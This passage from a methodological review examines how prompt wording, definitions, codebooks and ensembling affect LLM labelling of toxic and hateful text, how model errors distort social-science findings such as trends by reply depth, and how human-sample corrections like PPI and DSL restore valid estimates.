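*Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi, 2026) combined four toxicity prompts that differed in content as well as wording. The default prompt asked whether a post was offensive. The other three asked the model to judge the post as a member of a particular demographic group. One named the group, one described its values, and one was optimized by another model. The gold labels came from annotators in that group.

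The researchers tested eight models on eight groups, for 64 combinations. A majority vote across prompts, weighted by each prompt's accuracy, was significantly better than the default prompt in 50 combinations and never significantly worse. Compared with the prompt describing the group's values, the vote was better in 25 and worse in 10, so voting was not reliably better than picking a good prompt.

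A small classifier trained on human labels to combine the four yes/no answers did better, beating the values prompt in 47 combinations and losing in none. For Qwen2.5 14B, F1 averaged over the eight groups was 0.70 with the default prompt, 0.73 with either the values prompt or the weighted vote, and 0.76 with the trained classifier. For Llama 3.1 70B, the trained classifier and the weighted vote were almost tied at 0.78.

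No voting method can correct an error that all the prompts share. If every wording leads a model to call "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic, the majority vote will be toxic too. Liu warns that voting can even reinforce such errors by making them look consistent. The trained classifier could correct some of them. It learns a label for each of the 16 possible patterns of four yes/no answers, so it could label comments non-toxic even when all four prompts flag them, if most such comments in its training data were harmless. But it would then miss every toxic comment that all four prompts flag, because the four answers are its only input.

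## Experiments that vary how much the prompt explains

Some researchers argue that studies of prompt wording exaggerate the problem, because rewording changes a model's labels mainly when the prompt explains too little, the model is small or the texts are ambiguous. If they are right, a researcher with a detailed prompt and a capable model can mostly stop worrying about wording. The experiments support much of this argument, but the best ones didn't involve toxicity or hate speech.

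### Prompts that barely state the task

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the reported sensitivity to extremely short prompts. A typical one gives a film review followed by "Sentiment:" and relies on the model to continue with a suitable word. They compared ten prompts of this kind with ten that state the task and list the permitted labels.

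The longer prompts often helped. When Llama 3.1 8B answered multiple-choice exam questions, its average accuracy rose from 44% to 57%, and the standard deviation across the ten prompts fell from 14 percentage points to less than one. But when Llama 3.2 3B classified film reviews, the longer prompts lowered accuracy from 83% to 78% and raised the standard deviation from 5 to 12 points. Both models were base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions.

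Prompts this short can't explain most of the effects in moderation studies, whose prompts normally name the category and list the possible answers. Both toxicity questions in *"HOT" ChatGPT* included Jigsaw's definition, yet they produced very different flag rates. But a one-sentence definition may still be too little, since the instructions for human annotators can exceed a thousand words.

### Codebooks as prompts

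In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested prompts of that length. They took three codebooks from economics experiments. A codebook is a manual that tells human annotators how to label texts. One of the three is for recognizing a promise in chat messages between players who contribute to a shared fund. The other two are for grading the strategic thinking in a player's message, on four levels for a voting game and six for a set of coordination games.

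The researchers divided each codebook into definitions of the categories, a description of the game, the theory behind the levels (for strategic thinking only) and worked examples. Then they gave four models prompts with different combinations of these parts. They also varied formatting, framing, wording and reasoning effort, making about 703,000 requests in total. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent for prompts with a one-line description of the categories, the codebook without its examples, and the codebook with them.

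| | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2 → 74.2 → 88.2 | 47.4 → 81.3 → 84.0 | 49.6 → 81.0 → 81.7 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 60.9 → 64.3 → 72.0 | 52.5 → 70.2 → 78.3 | 53.1 → 68.9 → 70.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 → 66.2 → 86.7 | 50.1 → 83.0 → 83.6 | 43.6 → 74.6 → 77.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 → 63.3 → 78.5 | 53.1 → 70.8 → 82.8 | 38.8 → 64.4 → 68.2 |

With full codebooks, GPT-5.4 reached 82–88% agreement with people, and the other three models reached 68–87%. The paper gives the GPT-5.4 range as its result for full codebooks.

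For strategic thinking, the codebook raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by more than 30 points even without examples. For promises, it added only one point, probably because the model had already learned roughly what a promise is in training. Adding the codebook's 21 examples of promises and empty talk raised accuracy by another 14 points. With those examples, the one-line prompt did about as well as the full codebook. On the voting game, more reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 11.5 points with the one-line prompt and made no significant difference with the codebook.

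The researchers also changed the formatting or framing of a prompt while keeping its content the same. For example, they replaced headings and bullet points with plain text, or told the model that it was a behavioral economist. For each model and prompt length, the table lists how many of the 12 formatting comparisons and 9 framing comparisons showed a significant increase or decrease in accuracy.

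| | One-line prompt | Codebook without examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

Across the four models, the codebooks cut the number of significant effects from 30 to 6, which is good evidence that presentation matters less when a prompt is detailed. With short prompts, the effects also had no consistent direction. Framing often helped the smaller Qwen model and often hurt the larger one, so a researcher couldn't use these results to choose a better format.

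With the codebook, such changes had four significant effects on GPT-5.4, more than on any other model, so the paper's summary that they had none isn't quite accurate. Three of the four came from prompts with a sentence that named the kind of game. These prompts raised accuracy by about 3 points, and the sentence arguably adds information. Rewording had less effect. When the prompt had no examples, translating it into Turkish or German and back changed every model's accuracy by less than one point.

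These results are about accuracy, which can stay the same while many labels change. The researchers also used a strict significance cutoff (p < 0.001). If exactly one of two prompts gave the right label on 10% of the 493 voting-game messages, the accuracy gap would have to be nearly 5 points to count as significant.

The gold labels make these tasks easier than moderation because Çelebi and Penczynski kept only the items on which both human annotators agreed. Agreement on the promise data was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48. Çelebi and Penczynski describe economics experiments as a best case, because the players write about a narrow subject under known rules, and warn that the results may not carry over to tweets or Reddit threads.

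They also suggest testing whether a prompt contains enough information by rewording it and checking whether the labels stay the same. But a prompt can pass this test and still lack something important. In their own promise task, rewording the codebook barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy, yet adding examples raised it by 14 points.

### Texts that divide people

The prompt may matter most for the messages that Çelebi and Penczynski left out. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested this with 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, on subjects such as taxes, gun control and negative campaigning. Its three authors, all doctoral students, labelled the texts independently.

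They built their prompts from six optional parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, classification rules, alternative names for the label, a description of the study and its data, and an instruction to think step by step. Including or omitting each part gives 2⁶ = 64 prompts. Seven open models labelled every text with all 64. For each model and text, the researchers then calculated the Gini impurity:

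Gini impurity = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of the 64 prompts that produce a yes. The Gini impurity is 0 if all the prompts produce the same label and 0.5 if they split evenly. If 48 prompts produce a yes and 16 a no, p is 0.75 and the Gini impurity is 0.375. The impurity is the chance that two prompts picked at random produce different labels, so its average over many texts is the share of texts on which two random prompts disagree. The table combines the paper's averages for its more and less reliable studies.

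| | Texts on which all three people agreed | Texts that divided them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 18% |

For every model except Mistral, two prompts disagreed two to four times as often on texts that the three people labelled differently as on texts that all three labelled the same way. But ambiguity explains only part of the disagreement. The texts people disagreed on made up 28% of the total and accounted for 46–59% of the disagreement between prompts in those six models.

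The 64 prompts also differ in content, so some of the disagreement may reasonably result from missing rules. Classification rules helped most, raising agreement with the human labels by about 3 percentage points on average, while a definition of the topic added only 0.6 points. The experiment did not test any large commercial models.

Ambiguity can come from the instructions as well as the texts. One task was to decide whether a Cold War document was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. When the researchers rewrote the codebook for this task with clearer rules and examples, agreement among the three human annotators (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached similar agreement with them, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse than with the old codebook. The new codebook may explain only part of the annotators' improvement, since they had already labelled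 the same texts once and one of them had written the new rules.

### People who get the same changes

People's answers also depend on their instructions. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open models the same altered instructions for rating how offensive a text is and for naming the emotion in it. For each text and instruction, they collected ten human answers and 100 answers from each model. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much these answers differed from those given under the original instruction. The divergence is 0 when the labels appear in the same proportions in both sets of answers.

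The human answers shifted more on average, with a divergence of 0.32 compared with 0.22 for the models. This doesn't show that people are more sensitive, because different people answered each version, and two groups of ten would differ somewhat even with identical instructions. The variation between changes is more informative. The human divergence was nearly the same for every change, with a standard deviation of 0.03. For the models the standard deviation was 0.14, so some changes barely affected them and others affected them a lot.

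People's offensiveness ratings did shift significantly when the labels ran from most to least offensive, when the scale had seven points, and when the instructions added definitions or asked for a confidence score. Capital letters, a spelling mistake in the labels, and "and" in place of "or" made no significant difference. The significance tests may overstate the evidence because they treat all answers as independent, even though each person rated 20 texts.

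In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) compared people with newer models on a moderation task. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Every prompt gave the same definitions and basic instructions, but the prompts differed in whether they asked about the two categories together or separately, presented one tweet or six at a time, and requested a confidence score. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement. The median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same prompt and 0.76 between different prompts for the same model.

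They also had human labels for the same tweets, collected with five versions of the task. Across versions, the share of tweets labeled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points for people and 4.6 for models. For hate speech, the figures were 2.7 and 5.1. These comparisons are rough because people and models didn't get the same versions. Still, testing instructions on people seems a poor way to predict what a model will do, since asking about both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised it by 2.7 points for models.

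This experiment is the best evidence against relying on a detailed prompt alone. The prompt gave the models definitions and an example, but their labels still changed with the layout of the task.

### When a definition helps

Adding a dataset's definition of toxicity or hate speech to the prompt improves accuracy only slightly, even though definitions differ between datasets. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models from 2023 to 2025 on five toxicity datasets. Average accuracy was 80.3% when the prompt only named the category and 82.0% when it included the dataset's definition. Adding the definition changed 11.3% of the labels, so about 6.5% of labels must have gone from wrong to right and 4.8% from right to wrong.

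The definition also barely changed how well the models separated positive from negative examples. Average AUROC, calculated from the models' stated confidence, fell from 0.868 to 0.864. Without Mistral 7B, whose AUROC fell sharply, the average rose by 0.004. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore probably came from a better threshold.

Adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt can easily make classification worse. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) gave three small models prompts with no definition, the dataset's own definition, or one of many definitions they assembled from standard parts. The table shows macro F1 without a definition and with the dataset's own. HateCheck consists of artificial test sentences, Learning from the Worst of deliberately difficult posts, and Measuring Hate Speech of real comments.

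| | HateCheck | Learning from the Worst | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 → 0.77 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.56 → 0.54 | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.74 → 0.75 |

The correct definition lowered macro F1 in five of the nine cases. Llama already flagged too many harmless texts, and a definition generally made it flag more of them. Mistral already missed a lot of hate speech, and a definition generally made it flag fewer harmless texts. The definition seems to have moved each model's threshold for flagging text further in the wrong direction.

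Definitions helped more when they addressed the errors a model was making. Mistral scored highest on HateCheck (0.82) and Learning from the Worst (0.62) with a definition that mentioned irony and coded language, listed attributes such as race and religion, and described the possible consequences of hate speech. Adding a statement that attacks on someone's opinions or personality are not hate speech cut Mistral's errors on misleading but harmless texts from 35% to 23%, but raised its errors on hateful texts with disguised spelling from 21% to 29%. Researchers who add an exception to a prompt should therefore check what else the model stops flagging.

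### The model's own notion of toxicity

A model's training data contains many discussions of toxicity, so its labels may depend on what it learned from them as well as on the definition in the prompt. To measure this, Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain what makes content toxic, then used text-comparison models to score how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to its definition tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41.

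We would expect this if learned notions of toxicity affect the labels. But the researchers controlled only for differences between datasets. A more capable model might both write a better explanation and label more accurately, without one causing the other.

As a more direct test, the researchers also gave the models definitions that belonged to other datasets. Compared with the matching definition, a narrow definition of hate speech lowered the flag rate by about 12 percentage points, and a broad definition from online gaming raised it by about 13. So the models applied the definition they were given, even when it was the wrong one. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it didn't indicate that the definition was wrong.

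Despite these shifts, average accuracy with the wrong definitions was 80.0%, almost the same as with no definition. One wrong definition scored 82.6%, slightly higher than the right ones. It made the models flag fewer texts, which tends to improve accuracy when most texts are harmless.

Casanova and colleagues conclude that a model's learned notion of a category limits which errors a prompt can correct. Extra instructions or examples fixed only 34.8% of the errors that the models made with the category name alone, and 20.8% of the errors they made with more than 90% confidence. However, an error that remains after adding a definition may be due to a wrong gold label or to raters who understood the definition differently. Related definitions require the same label for most texts, so accuracy wouldn't change much even if a model followed each of them perfectly. Testing only the texts on which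 two definitions require different labels would be more informative.

When Weng and colleagues made a safety policy more lenient, many of the newer models' verdicts changed, so these models appear to follow written rules quite closely. A learned notion of toxicity may therefore matter most when the prompt leaves something open, such as how rude a remark has to be to count as toxic.

### What moderation tasks lack

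A researcher who uses a language model to label toxic comments can probably reduce its sensitivity to wording by choosing a capable model and writing a detailed prompt. The ambiguity of the comments is harder to control, because even trained raters often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. Leaving out the disputed comments would make the labels more stable, but moderators have to decide about those comments too.

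Worked examples may help more than longer definitions in classifying toxicity. "Toxic" is a familiar word, as is "promise", and examples helped GPT-5.4 classify promises far more than definitions did. However, Casanova and colleagues found that four randomly chosen examples raised average accuracy on toxicity by only 1.2 points. Twenty examples chosen to show the boundary between toxic and non-toxic text might do better, but none of these experiments tried that and then reworded the prompt. Until one does, it is safer to assume that the wording of a moderation prompt affects measured accuracy, even with a current model and a good codebook.

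## What prompt choice does to research findings

Social scientists usually label comments to answer a question, such as how common toxicity is on a forum or whether it is more common in one group of comments than in another. The number of errors a model makes doesn't alone determine whether that answer is right, because many errors can cancel out and a few can skew a comparison if most of them fall in the same group.

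### Estimating a share

The simplest kind of finding is a proportion, such as the share of a forum's comments that are toxic. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, but prompt A flags 208 and prompt B flags 74. A researcher would therefore report a share of 21% with prompt A or 7% with prompt B, when the true share is 10%.

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, measured this effect with real prompts. Three small open models labelled 280 tweets as against abortion, in favor of it, or neither. The first prompt gave only the task. The second also described the model as "deeply committed to safety, fairness, and avoiding harm", the third called it a text-classification function, and the fourth let it reason briefly before answering. The table shows the percentage of tweets that each model labelled as against abortion, compared with 67.5% in the gold labels.

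| | Task only | Safety | Function | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.9 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.9 | 46.1 | 47.1 | 40.7 |
| Zephyr 7B | 27.9 | 25.0 | 28.2 | 29.6 |

Using Mistral with different but sensible prompts, one researcher would report that a minority of the tweets oppose abortion and another that a majority do. Even the best estimate is 13.6 points too low, so a better prompt would not have solved the problem. The effect of a prompt also varied by model, as asking for reasoning raised Mistral's estimate and lowered Qwen's. The models are old, with 7 billion parameters each, and the tweets cover a single topic, so the size of the errors probably doesn't carry over to current models.

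An estimated share can also be right by luck. On a set of 500 tweets, Zephyr labelled 43.0% as hate speech, exactly the gold figure, although it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. The two kinds of error happened to cancel. They wouldn't cancel on a forum with less hate speech, because

reported share = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true share

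If Zephyr kept the same error rates on a forum where 10% of posts are hateful, it would label about 28% of all posts hateful. A researcher comparing the two would find a gap of 15 points instead of 33. Errors that occur at the same rate in both groups shrink a difference but can't create one.

### Comparing groups in 37 tasks

In practice, models' errors often create differences. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science datasets, on subjects such as hate speech, ideology and humor. They used five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, for example whether tweets containing the word "Trump" are more likely to present content moderation as a problem.

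For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with a model's labels. They counted the model's result as wrong if its labels gave a significant difference where the human labels gave none, no significant difference where the human labels gave one, or a significant difference in the opposite direction. The overall risk is the average of the error rates for hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels.

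| | False differences | Real differences missed | Real differences reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The strongest models tested led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases. GPT-4o missed far fewer real differences than the tiny Llama model, but it produced just as many false ones. Random labels rarely produced false differences, because random errors affect both groups alike. The models produced false differences much more often, which suggests that their errors were more common in some groups than in others.

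The 26% may be somewhat too high. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as the truth, so they counted a hypothesis with a p-value of 0.06 under those labels as having no difference. The rate of false differences approached 70% near the usual cutoff of 0.05, and some of these may be real differences that narrowly missed significance under the human labels. But the researchers' estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

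A high F-score didn't rule out wrong conclusions. In one task, a model and prompt with a weighted F1 of 0.93 had a risk of 50%. This may be partly because weighted F1 can hide poor performance on a rare class, but any overall measure of accuracy can have the same problem. Camuffo and colleagues explain that if labelling errors are correlated with the variables in a regression, the estimates can be wrong however small the average error is.

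The size of a difference is even harder to get right than its direction. When GPT-4o correctly detected a significant difference, its estimate was within 10% of the human one only 2.7% of the time. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found a milder problem in a published study of an educational program. The program had a positive and significant effect regardless of which model scored the students' writing, but its estimated size varied substantially between models.

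### Choosing a prompt after seeing the result

A researcher could also try several models and prompts and report whichever combination gives the desired result. Baumann and colleagues found that at least one combination produced a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. With only the seven best models, this fell to 69.7%. The 94.4% figure comes from choosing both the model and the prompt, although their abstract describes this as taking "just a handful of prompt paraphrases". With 18 models and at least five prompts, the researcher gets at least 90 attempts per hypothesis. If each attempt independently had the usual 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in 90 attempts would be 99%.

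The same study found that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance in the risk of a wrong conclusion. This is consistent with the 94.4% because the two figures measure different things. Suppose two prompts each produce false differences for 30 of 100 hypotheses, and 10 of those hypotheses are the same for both. The average risk is 30% under both prompts, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation in risk. But a researcher who picks the prompt after seeing the results can get a false difference for any of 50 hypotheses.

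The variance figure also measures less than it seems to. The analysis recorded only whether a prompt included examples and whether it was detailed, so it couldn't detect the effect of a particular paraphrase. It also included F1 as a separate factor, so any benefit a better prompt had through accuracy would be attributed to F1 instead of the prompt. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variation. The result is good evidence that adding detail or examples won't make conclusions reliable, but it doesn't show that wording is unimportant.

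The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested models released up to May 2026 on questions with known answers. In one task, the models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. Presumably none were, because the reviews predate public chatbots. The researchers tried 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, how randomly the model picked its words, and whether it judged reviews one or ten at a time. They counted a result as a false finding if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written.

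This happened in 23 of the 197 combinations with usable answers. In eight configurations where it judged reviews one at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called none of them AI-written, but it called 11–13% AI-written when it judged ten at a time. The five newest models never reached 3%. In 17 of the 23 cases, the false finding also disappeared when the researchers used the same configuration with the next model released. They therefore propose publishing the prompt and analysis plan before the model used in the study exists.

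The paper's second task provides weaker evidence. The models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories, and a result counted as a false finding if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs, when the true figure is about half. By the paper's calculation, a result is significant only at 59% or above, which just two of 184 combinations reached. Combinations that reached 53% with one model did so again with the next 27% of the time, close to the rate of about 24% for all combinations, so most of these cases were probably noise.

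### How the word "you" created a trend

In these studies, the conclusion depended on which model or prompt the researcher chose. Yue and Vance found that nearly every prompt led to the same false conclusion about whether toxicity rises as an online conversation goes on. They fitted a straight line to toxicity against reply depth for 1.25 million news comments, where a comment that starts a thread has a depth of 0, a reply to it has a depth of 1, and so on. The the toxic share fell by 0.12 percentage points per level under the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 points under Claude Haiku's.

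Haiku flags 22% of the comments as toxic, compared with the crowd's 7.6%, but flagging too many comments doesn't by itself create a rise. Yue and Vance prove that

model's slope = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × human slope + effect of false positives that vary with depth + effect of true positives that vary with depth

Haiku flags 65.1% of the toxic comments and 18.8% of the non-toxic ones. If these rates were the same at every depth, the share of comments it flags would fall by about 0.06 points per level. Instead, it wrongly flags more comments as threads get deeper, which accounts for 90% of the gap between its slope and the crowd's.

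Haiku wrongly flags more comments deeper in a thread, mainly because those comments more often contain the word "you". Among comments that the crowd called non-toxic, Haiku flags 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater's rate rises only from 6% to 10%. Replies address the person they answer, so these words appear in 23% of the non-toxic comments that start a thread and 61% of those at least six levels down. Haiku flags non-toxic comments 16.9 points more often if they contain such a word, so the difference in how often these words appear would alone raise its false-positive rate by about 6 points between the top of a thread and the deep replies.

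Yue and Vance tested whether the word "you" was itself responsible for the false rise by replacing it with "they" and similar words in 24,116 comments. Haiku had labeled "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic, but it labeled "They're lecturing a fence post" not toxic. The replacements removed two thirds of the false rise.

The evidence is against the objection that replies that say "you" really are ruder and that the crowd missed this because raters saw each comment without the one it answered. Ratings from people who did see the earlier comment also fell slightly with depth. Among comments that no rater had marked for any kind of toxicity, Haiku still flagged 8% of those without "you" and 43% of those that used it four or more times.

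### Changing the prompt didn't remove the trend

Haiku's false rise remained when Yue and Vance used the 0–100 ratings and flagged only as many comments as the crowd calls toxic. On a sample of 60,668 comments, the gap between Haiku's slope and the crowd's fell from 1.19 to 0.39 points per level, but that was still enough to turn the crowd's slight fall into a rise.

The experiment can't show how much of this improvement is due to the rating format, because the two prompts also define toxicity differently. When Yue and Vance set the threshold on Haiku's ratings to flag 20% of comments, close to its flag rate with four options, the gap was 0.51, so most of Haiku's improvement came from the new prompt and not from flagging fewer comments. Most of Sonnet's improvement came from flagging fewer comments. Its gap was 1.40 with four options and 1.22 with ratings at a similar flag rate, and fell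 to 0.49 only when Sonnet flagged as few comments as the crowd. A fair test of the format would keep the definition and the flag rate the same.

The researchers also tried other prompts on Haiku:

| Prompt | Gap between Haiku's slope and the crowd's |
|---|---|
| Main prompt, four options | 1.24 |
| Adds that addressing someone is not in itself toxic | 1.50 |
| Definitions in the third person | 1.31 |
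| Eight labelled examples | 1.53 |
| Extended reasoning | 2.07 |
| Four options in reverse order, reworded | 1.07 |
| Yes/no question | 0.91 |

(The last two come from a separate run on slightly more comments. The main prompt's gap differs a little from the earlier 1.19 because the researchers ran it again.)

Even an explicit instruction to ignore the problem made it worse. All seven prompts in the table produced a rise, so a researcher who tried them all would find the same false trend each time.

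Choosing the prompt with the best accuracy wouldn't have helped either. Yue and Vance compared the main prompt with versions that added eight examples, 16 examples or extended reasoning. The version with eight examples agreed best with the human labels, but it made the false rise larger. F1 can't detect this error because it depends only on how many comments the model gets right and wrong, while the slope also depends on where in the thread those comments are. A model with an F1 of about 0.91 that flagged as many comments as the crowd could produce any slope from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, depending on which comments it got wrong.

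Those are worst cases, and real errors rarely follow such a damaging pattern. Among all the labelers Yue and Vance tested, those that agreed more with people usually distorted findings less. The most accurate labelers never reversed a finding, but they were trained classifiers, and some had learned from the same raters' labels.

The false rise also doesn't appear in every case. Gemma 3 27B had no clear distortion when it flagged as many comments as the crowd. On Reddit and Gab conversations, Haiku's labels correctly showed hate speech falling with depth, but the fall was about half as steep as in the human labels. On Gab, the fall disappeared when Haiku was given the toxicity question instead of the hate-speech question. Someone who treated the two questions as interchangeable would draw the wrong conclusion about hate speech, though the toxicity result isn't necessarily an error.

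### Correcting an estimate with human labels

One standard remedy is to measure the model's error rates on a human-labelled sample and adjust for them. For a slope like Haiku's, this means dividing by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same at every depth. Here they differed, and the correction increases Haiku's false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

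A better method is to measure the error in the estimate itself. The researcher has the model label every comment, has people label a random sample, and calculates

corrected share = model's share in the whole dataset + (human share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose Haiku flags 22.3% of all the news comments. In a random sample of 1,000 comments, people call 76 toxic and Haiku flags 223. The correction is 7.6% − 22.3%, or −14.7 points, which brings the estimated share of toxic comments down to 7.6%. Because the sample is random, the correction is right on average whatever mistakes the model makes. A poor prompt makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

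The sample has to be random. If people label only the comments that look difficult, the model's errors in the sample won't represent its errors elsewhere. Researchers can still sample some comments more often than others, as long as they know each comment's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

The same idea works for slopes and group differences. Its best-known versions are prediction-powered inference (PPI) and design-based supervised learning (DSL). *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for both: the Python package ppi_py and the R package dsl.

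### The cost in statistical power

Corrected estimates have wider margins of error than a naive analysis of all the model's labels, because they depend on a small human sample. This lowers statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. For the share of toxic news comments, Haiku's error rates and a random sample of 1,000 give these 95% margins:

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
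|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.64 |
| Full correction of Haiku's share | ±2.62 |
| Correction with the best weight on Haiku's labels | ±1.57 |

The full correction is less precise than ignoring Haiku's labels, because Haiku makes so many errors that estimating their average adds more noise than its labels remove. Newer versions of PPI avoid this by choosing how much weight to give the model's labels. Here the best weight is only about 0.19, and 1,000 human labels combined with Haiku's are about as precise as 1,100 human labels alone. If a model found 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged only 2% of the others, combining its labels with 1,000 human labels would be about as precise as using 2,400 human labels alone. So the choice of prompt still matters after correction, because a prompt that better separates toxic comments from the rest reduces the number of human labels a study needs.

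Keeping the model's probabilities can also help. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that using them instead of only the most likely label can materially affect the precision of a corrected estimate.

Small effects are expensive to detect even with an efficient method. Yue and Vance's own method, Threadsafe, sends people the comments that affect the slope most and whose labels are hardest to predict. These are its typical margins for the change in toxicity per reply level:

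| Human labels | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 250 | ±1.34 |
| 1,000 | ±0.54 |
| 8,000 | ±0.16 |

A thousand labels are enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. But the human labels show a fall of only 0.12, and a study with 8,000 labels would have about a 30% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require roughly 30,000 labels. In Yue and Vance's simulations, DSL's intervals for such trends were about a third wider than Threadsafe's, so DSL would need nearly twice as many labels for the same precision.

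Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off in their 37 tasks. Adding human labels to the model's labels without a correction still produced false differences in 30–38% of cases. One correction method reduced that rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also missed more real differences, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, researchers did better by analyzing 1,000 human labels alone, which led to wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases.

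That comparison probably makes human labels alone look better than they would in a large study. None of the datasets had more than about 10,000 texts, and the human sample could make up as much as 70% of one, which left little for the model's labels to add. But the result is consistent with the arithmetic for Haiku: when a model is inaccurate and the human sample is reasonably large, the model's labels may not be worth using.

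A correction also doesn't stop a researcher from trying many prompts and reporting the best result, as Thomas and colleagues point out. It should make this harder if the human sample stays the same, because every prompt's estimate is then tied to the same human labels. But with enough attempts, a borderline result could still become significant.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a method for correcting errors using labels from at least three imperfect labelers, which may be people or models. Using only language models would avoid the need for human labels and be much cheaper, but it is risky because different models often make the same mistakes, as *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) notes. All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested flagged too many harmless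 comments containing "you", so comparing their labels with one another might not have revealed the problem.

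## Separating the effect of the prompt from the quality of the model

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two models is better at finding toxic comments, and tests both with the same four prompt variants on the same comments. These are the F1 scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
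| Model B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| B's lead | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Even with correctly calculated F1 scores, the researcher would conclude that A is clearly better if they used only prompt 2, and that B is better by a larger margin if they used only prompt 3.

### What "better" means

The researcher should decide what to compare before running anything, because the choice can change which model ranks higher. B has the higher average over the four prompts, which is the relevant comparison if other people will write their own prompts or if the aim is to describe the models in general. A scores higher when each model gets its best prompt (0.70 against 0.68), which matters to a team that will tune one prompt and keep using it. If a platform's policy or an earlier study sets the prompt, only that prompt's column matters.

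Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, recommend choosing the measure by the purpose of the evaluation in this way. They suggest the maximum over prompts for a particular application and the average for developers who describe a new model. For products that need both, such as a chatbot with many functions, they propose a combined score:

combined score = (1 − (maximum − average)) × maximum

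This is 0.94 × 0.70 = 0.658 for A and 0.97 × 0.68 = 0.660 for B. The two scores are nearly equal because B's steadier performance makes up for its lower maximum.

A comparison of tuned models is fair only if every model gets the same tuning. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested the effect of unequal tuning on embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and classification. When one model got its best prompt and the others got their default or worst prompts, any model in the study could come first, including the one that was last with default prompts. In a less extreme case, where the other models all kept their default prompts, giving one model its best prompt still moved it from fifth place to third. A paper makes much the same unfair comparison when it tests a carefully tuned new system against an untuned baseline.

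### Crossing models with prompts

A crossed design tests every model with every prompt on the same texts. If model A had been tested only with prompts 1 and 2 and model B only with prompts 3 and 4, their scores could differ because of the models, the prompts or both, and no analysis could separate these causes. Using the same texts also keeps prevalence and text difficulty equal for both models.

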